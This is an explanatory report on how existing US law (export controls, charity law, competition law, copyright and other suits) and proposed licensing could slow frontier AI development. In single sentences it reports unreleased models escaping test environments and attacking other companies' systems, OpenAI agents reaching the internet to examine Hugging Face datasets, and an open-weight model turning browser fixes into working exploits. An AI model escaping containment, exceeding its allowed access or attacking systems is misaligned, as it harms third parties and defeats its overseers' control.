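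It is harder to say whether answering a prompt from abroad counts as an export, because the user never receives the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The regulation Commerce cited also concerns military intelligence in a few named countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

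Commerce could reply that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

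A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. On 26 June Commerce let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement before any court had ruled. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the bureau that enforces export controls later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to.

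The order was faster and broader than the Italian ban on ChatGPT, and it also affected development. If it had lasted, it would have kept foreign researchers away from the models they were working on, including some who, Rozenshtein points out, might have fixed the flaw. But the government targeted one company, gave no public standard, and negotiated an end to the order after 18 days. The episode is good evidence that officials can quickly stop a frontier release under existing law, but it does little to show that they could keep one stopped.

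It also affected OpenAI. On 2 June President Trump had signed an order on AI that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a general release twelve days later, on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The centre, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that a voluntary scheme becomes a requirement to get permission in practice when companies have just seen what happens to one that refuses.

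### OpenAI and charity law

Charity law gave two state officials influence over OpenAI because the company began as a charity. Its founders set it up in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit whose purpose was to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. A charity must keep using its assets for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that duty. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it is based, therefore had authority over it.

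In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into an ordinary profit-making company that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, it dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI needed their agreement, and SoftBank, one of its largest investors, could reduce its investment if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025. In October 2025 they let a revised plan go ahead. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, then worth roughly $130 billion.

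The attorneys general also obtained conditions on safety:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the charity's mission and not the interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee that belongs to the foundation can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
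- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to how it is governed.

The third condition creates a standing power to stop a frontier release, which none of the other old laws has produced. But the attorneys general gave that power to insiders. When the deal closed, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the committee can stop a release only if a few people are willing to overrule their colleagues. The negotiations also did not visibly slow OpenAI's work, and the company released GPT-5 in August 2025 while they were going on.

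Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it tens of millions of dollars, tried to enforce its charitable purpose himself by suing in 2024, claiming that its leaders had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. Musk also owned a competitor, xAI. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before trial. The case, *Musk v. OpenAI*, went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and that May an advisory jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The judge adopted the finding, so the case did not settle whether the restructuring had betrayed the charity's purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

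Few other frontier developers are exposed to charity law. Google, Meta and xAI have never been charities, and Anthropic has been a for-profit company from the start.

### Competition law and a joint pause

The laws above let officials or donors restrain a single developer, but competition law can stop developers from agreeing to restrain themselves. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development of frontier AI in 2026, after unreleased models escaped their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the others, so each has a reason to want an agreement.

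The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts normally treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever the reasons for it. An agreement between AI companies to postpone their next generation of models could look like such a deal. Customers could sue for three times their losses, and in the worst cases executives can go to prison.

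Safety is a weak defence under US competition law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that nobody may defend an agreement under the Sherman Act by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that only Congress can make that choice.

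Governments have also acted against companies that agreed to hold a technology back. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers that agreed to hold back risky AI would claim to be protecting the public, which the carmakers' agreements harmed. But an American court would face much the same legal question, and it might suspect that the leading companies were protecting their lead.

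Lawyers and researchers who favour coordination take the risk of breaching competition law seriously. *Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposed that all developers pause certain work whenever one of them found dangerous abilities in a model, and named competition law as a major obstacle. LawAI went further and blamed fear of competition law for the lack of cooperation on safety. That seems too strong, since Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety together. Sharing information about hazards or agreeing on tests carries much less legal risk than agreeing to stop work.

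A company may lawfully pause by itself. Companies may also jointly ask legislators to require a pause, because American courts protect joint lobbying even when it aims to limit competition. If a statute then ordered all of them to stop, they could comply without making an agreement. A public promise to pause if named rivals do the same is riskier, since the Federal Trade Commission has treated some invitations to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted.

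Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the same law Biden used for his reporting duty, lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies that help national defence. Participants get a defence against civil and criminal competition cases for what they do under the agreement. LawAI suggests that developers could use it to pause, or to set an agreed pace for increasing the size of training runs. In 2020 the federal emergency agency approved an agreement under section 708 that let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. That agreement aimed to increase supply rather than restrict it, and the Justice Department would have to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could achieve the purpose of a pause. But section 708 expressly provides for agreements between companies, so relying on it would require much less of a court than the export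 order did.

No exemption from competition law for a joint pause appears to have been granted by early December 2026. An exemption would not be enough by itself. LawAI expects American developers to slow down only if Chinese ones do too, and an American exemption cannot bind companies in China. Its article proposes that the United States lift its restrictions on China's access to chips in return for a mutual slowdown. Competition law probably discourages developers from even discussing a pause in detail, but if Congress removed that legal risk, commercial rivalry and the lack of a deal with China would remain.

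## Proposals to use existing law to slow AI on purpose

Competition law may prevent AI developers from agreeing to slow down, but a court can order a developer to stop without any such agreement. Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI therefore want to help others sue the developers. Unlike the record companies that sued Napster to protect their songs, supporters of this strategy mainly want the delay, and would back claims about copying, privacy or pollution to get it.

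People have discussed using existing law to slow AI since 2022, mostly on internet forums about the risks of advanced AI. One early suggestion was to pay for artists to sue OpenAI over DALL-E 2, an image generator trained on their work. If the artists won, developers would need a licence for everything they trained on, so they would have less data and weaker models. The suggestion was based on the investor Peter Thiel's secret funding of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's privacy suit against the news site Gawker. In 2016 a jury awarded Hogan $140 million, and Gawker went bankrupt.

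Another suggestion was a charity that would give legal help to people harmed by AI products, much as the Electronic Frontier Foundation does in cases about internet freedom. Its supporters wanted to help the claimants and also hoped the publicity would scare investors and new companies away from AI.

Others want alliances with people who already object to AI. *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says readers can "fund lawsuits by creatives and privacy advocates to protect their data rights". It also suggests helping unions negotiate contracts under which nobody has to use AI.

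The most ambitious version would challenge everything a developer needs. Copyright and privacy law would limit the data it can use, employment law would protect the poorly paid people who label that data, and environmental law would limit its data centres. Consumer and product safety law would limit what it sells. The theory is that a company that builds one system for every purpose, using everything it can find online, probably breaks many laws in many countries.

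### Why supporters prefer old laws

A lawsuit under existing law needs only a claimant, a defendant and a judge, so nobody has to pass a new statute. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), members of Congress proposed more than 150 bills on AI in 2023 and 2024, and none of them created a general safety law. International agreement can take even longer than legislation. Governments began discussing the control of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1946 but did not sign the treaty against their spread until 1968.

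The claimants also pay most of the cost. Record labels and newspapers have their own lawyers, and lawyers for poorer claimants often work for a share of the award. After Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, copyright lawyers have a strong financial incentive to bring AI cases and little need for charitable funding. A donor could concentrate on cases too small or too unusual to attract anyone else.

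Supporters also think old laws are hard to weaken by lobbying. A company can lobby to weaken a bill while legislators are drafting it, but once someone sues under an old law, the company has to defend itself in court. It would also have to get many laws changed. For example, if the EU loosens its data protection rules for AI training, German songwriters can still sue over their lyrics.

Governments have mostly had to remove these legal obstacles one at a time. But the US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI against the newspapers and with xAI against the NAACP, and a single act of the Texas legislature ended every local ride-hailing rule in the state.

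Environmental campaigners have used a similar strategy for years. In the United States, the Sierra Club fought coal plants one by one on whatever legal grounds it could find, and many closed or never opened. Cheap natural gas also did much to make coal plants unprofitable, so the lawsuits were only part of the reason.

Opposition to data centres is growing in the same piecemeal way. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post, counts more than 800 community groups in 49 American states. According to the post, opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Like Data Center Watch's totals, these figures include both cancelled and delayed projects. The post argues that partners don't have to share a campaigner's beliefs about AI to be useful.

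A protest in London brought some of these partners together. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, spoke about the risk to human existence. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about holding technology monopolies to account and hardly mentioned AI.

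Some potential partners do not want to join. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, recommend using existing laws on negligence, consumer protection, competition and copyright against AI companies. But they think talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms and helps the companies by making their products sound powerful.

### Obeying the law and staying dangerous

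The main difficulty is that most of these laws protect something other than public safety, so a company can usually satisfy them without making its models less dangerous.

| Area of law | How a developer can comply | Effect on a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Buy or license the text | Little, since it learns much the same things from paid-for text |
| Data protection | Explain its use of data, and let people opt out | It may know less about some individuals |
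| Environmental and planning law | Get permits, use cleaner power or move | None, once the data centre has power |
| Employment | Pay data workers properly | None |
| Product liability | Add age checks and safer answers | Less misuse through the chatbot, but little effect on a model still in training |

Companies have also often been able to comply with little money or effort. Anthropic could have bought the books covered by its settlement for less than $10 million, and OpenAI got ChatGPT back into Italy largely by changing its website.

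Supporters answer with the example of a coal plant that an environmental group opposes because of its carbon emissions and neighbours oppose because it would spoil their view. They argue that the group would be foolish not to help the neighbours, even though the view has nothing to do with carbon. Good sites are hard to find, so the company may give up if the neighbours win.

The comparison suits data centres fairly well but suits copyright badly. A court that requires a licence lets the developer continue once it has one, much as a court might let the coal plant open once its owner has paid the neighbours for the lost view.

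The partners may also stop once they get what they want. Artists might accept royalties and bereaved families might accept compensation, and neither would make a frontier model safer. The claimants decide when to settle. Megan Garcia and the authors who sued Anthropic both settled before an appeal court had ruled on the main questions. Campaigners reply that many artists want the right to refuse, which a developer can't simply buy. But an American judge who agrees with the artists may still order payment instead of an injunction.

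A shortage of text might change the kind of AI that companies build. Language models learn mainly by predicting human writing. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results, needs much less text. Some forum writers worried that restricting text would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which they considered more likely to produce dangerous agents. Developers already combine the two methods, so a shortage would probably make them rely more on reinforcement learning.

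A few old laws, such as product liability and computer security law, are more closely tied to the danger. Product liability depends on someone getting hurt, and Weil's proposal would also charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. Computer security law could apply to cases like one in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet to examine datasets hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that talk of rogue agents made OpenAI's security failures look like unpredictable quirks, when ordinary rules on cybersecurity and corporate responsibility could have applied.

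These laws still work mostly after something has gone wrong, which may be too late if a model becomes dangerous suddenly during training.

### Lost cases, careful firms and pretexts

A claimant who sues too early or argues badly can make the law worse for later claimants. The film studios' defeat in 1984 gave later makers of copying equipment a defence. An early suit by artists against the makers of Stable Diffusion wrongly described the image generator as a collage tool.

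Supporters reply that they should prepare more carefully, for example by choosing claimants with strong evidence, hiring technical experts, and suing in countries where the law favours them. They add that in much of continental Europe one court's decision does not formally bind the next, though judges still read it. Careful preparation is sensible for a single organised campaign, but nobody controls who sues. Any of the more than 100 American copyright suits against AI companies could produce a bad ruling. A large victory could also backfire by persuading legislators to change the law, as Congress did for the makers of small aircraft in 1994.

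The costs would fall unevenly. Judging by the copyright cases, rich companies can buy licences that start-ups cannot afford, and companies that disclose their sources are easier to sue. A company that reported its own accidents would also be easier to sue, so a careful firm could lose more in court than a careless one.

One reply is that regulators could more easily watch a few large developers than many small ones. That may be true, but the remaining companies would be those that train the most capable models, and they would face less competition.

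Some people in AI safety also fear that nuisance suits would alienate sympathetic employees inside the companies. Supporters of the suits answer that years of friendly relations have not stopped the companies from building ever larger models, and that executives have little reason to make concessions to people who don't pressure them. Both could be right, since a suit may alienate those employees and still change what the company does.

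Some forum readers also thought that seeking a ban indirectly through copyright was dishonest, and that anyone who wants to ban a technology should argue for a ban. The usual reply is that the injuries are real, whatever the artists' backers think about AI, because the artists did not consent to the use of their work. Campaigning organisations have also long paid for test cases, and courts generally do not ask why a private claimant wants to enforce a right. Even so, the Gawker case alarmed many journalists, because a rich man had used someone else's claim to close a publication he disliked.

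Officials have much less freedom to act on a hidden motive. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's plan to ask about citizenship in the census, because its stated reason, enforcing voting rights, appeared contrived. A federal judge in California likewise ruled that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a security risk in retaliation. If a privacy regulator used its powers mainly to slow AI, it could lose in court for a similar reason, and companies might then doubt its motives in ordinary privacy cases.

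### An illustration: stopping the leader for a year

Even a complete court victory might achieve little if it stopped only one company. The court order in this illustration is imaginary, but the gap between the companies is based on a real estimate.

Suppose a court bars the leading developer from training or releasing anything new for twelve months. A rival three months behind is not bound by the order and continues at its usual pace. For the first three months, nobody improves on the leader's last model. Then the rival matches it and keeps improving, so from then on the best model in the world is about as good as the leader's would have been three months earlier. The twelve-month order delays the frontier by only about three months. In general, if an order lasts *D* months and the rival is *G* months behind, it delays the frontier by the smaller of *D* and *G*.

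The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026), which compares open-weight models with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, on an index that combines many tests of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew daily because no better open-weight model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

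If a court could stop every leading American developer at once, Moonshot, a Chinese company, would still be free to continue. But a court order normally binds only the companies in the case. An order against Anthropic would leave OpenAI and Google free to continue, much as an order against Sony would have left VHS recorders on sale. The leading American companies may be less than three months apart, so an order against one of them would cause a correspondingly short delay.

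Other measures show a longer gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. For cyberattack skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for two recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

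The calculation leaves out several things:

- **The rival's speed.** A rival that learns from the leader's publications, or trains on its model's answers, might slow down when the leader stops. It might also speed up, because it could hire the leader's staff and win its customers.
- **Unreleased models.** Raschka notes that the companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be wider. If the court banned only new releases, the leader could go on improving its models in-house.
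- **Appeals.** A higher court might suspend the order, as the Ninth Circuit did two days after the first Napster injunction.
- **The use of the time.** Three months reduce the danger only if somebody uses them to make AI safer or to write better rules.

The illustration would also leave an open-weight model as the best in the world, and no court could recall it. Open-weight models can already do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that one of them, GLM 5.3, took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

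### The case for general law

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, agrees that old laws should govern AI but opposes using them to slow it. He argues that lawmakers have repeatedly reacted to new technologies, from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, with wonder, then fear, then legislation. The resulting rules tend to favor the largest companies, which gain a great deal from influencing them, while everyone else loses too little to fight back. Legislators also have to guess how a technology will develop, and agencies can change their own rules only slowly.

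He prefers general principles that apply to everybody, such as the rules on fraud, contracts and injuries. If a product hurts people, its maker must compensate them, and any slowing of the technology is a side effect. He thinks changes to the law should be "rare, modest, and general".

*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) explains how existing law would apply to AI. Defamation liability depends on whether someone was at fault in publishing a false and damaging statement, regardless of whether a person or a chatbot composed it. After an accident involving an autonomous machine, a court can consider whether the design was defective, the warnings were adequate or the operator was careless. If the system is too complicated for the victim to show what went wrong, judges can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures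 that no legislator could have predicted.

They object to statutes about AI because the details go out of date. They expect many more models to cross thresholds based on training compute, such as those in California's S.B. 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, than legislators intended. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security worried instead that S.B. 1047's cost threshold would let powerful models escape regulation. Both can be right, because as computing gets cheaper, more models cross a fixed compute threshold and fewer cross a fixed cost threshold.

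General laws can hold a technology back just as technology-specific ones can, and legislators may take longer to notice. Ordinary injury law drove DuPont out of the implant market, and Congress had to pass a special statute to repair the damage. A very general definition of "aircraft" held back small commercial drones. This history gives less support to the idea that old, general law leaves room for experiment.

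Dickinson and Frazier accept that courts are slow and sometimes inconsistent, but they think slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is to lock a mistake into law. Their argument depends on early failures being small enough to learn from, as with defamation and car crashes, so it does not work if the first serious failure is an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down.

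They would still accept narrow, temporary statutes where "truly novel, systemic risks emerge", with three safeguards. A sunset clause would end the law unless legislators renewed it. A sunrise clause would delay its start until, for example, an agency had enough experts to enforce it. A compulsory review would check whether it had worked. They doubt that legislators would have the patience to do all this. Someone who thinks AI already poses such risks could accept this principle and still want a statute now.

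### Rules written for AI

Mark and Scher argue that the government should decide whether to allow an AI model before it comes out. Governments usually regulate after a disaster, as when the US created the FAA after a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, but that may be too late for an AI system that people cannot control. They describe a scheme in which a developer would need approval before training a model, before publishing its weights, and before letting outside customers use it.

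One proposal borrows from three existing regulators. The FAA certifies an aircraft's design and then separately approves its manufacture. The FDA follows a drug through several stages of testing. Nuclear regulators require accident prevention to be built into the plant, which for AI might mean keeping certain computers off the internet. Rules like these would target dangerous abilities directly. A developer that had licensed all its books and bought clean power could still fail under them if its model helped people make a biological weapon.

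Rules about a technology can be kept up to date. Luccioni and LaCroix cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments agreed to protect the ozone layer while scientists were still working out what was damaging it. Regular expert reviews led to amendments well into the 2010s. Luccioni and LaCroix also warn that licensing and computing thresholds could protect the largest AI companies from smaller competitors, which is also one of Dickinson's complaints.

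In the United States, a licensing scheme would also face constitutional challenges. If a court decided that a model or its answers were speech, a requirement to get approval first would be a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens. Courts allow some licensing of this kind, but only if the standards are clear, decisions are quick, the applicant can go to court, and the government justifies any refusal.

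A safety test could face a stricter standard if it depended on what the model said, as a test of whether a model will explain how to make a bioweapon does. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think this is possible, and rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court let the government ban teaching designated terrorist groups peaceful ways to resolve disputes, without proof that the groups were about to attack anyone. Mark and Scher expect the comparison to work better for biological weapons than for loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract.

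Keeping AI research secret would be much harder to defend. The government would have to prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published much of the same information. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown AI causing destruction of that kind, so a court might well refuse to block publication.

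A developer could also challenge the agency's procedure. The statute would have to make clear when a developer becomes entitled to approval, so that the developer could properly contest a refusal. The agency would need evidence for each of its tests, because courts strike down arbitrary rules.

White House review and public comment alone could delay those rules by eight months to a year. The White House can spend up to 90 days reviewing a proposed rule, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 for a complex rule, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. Before the rule took effect, an open-weight model might match the frontier model that prompted it, by Raschka's figures. Congress could shorten the process by exempting the agency from White House review or public comment. Courts have also excused agencies from public comment when security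 required it, as in a case about rules, issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that let the FAA revoke pilots' certificates.
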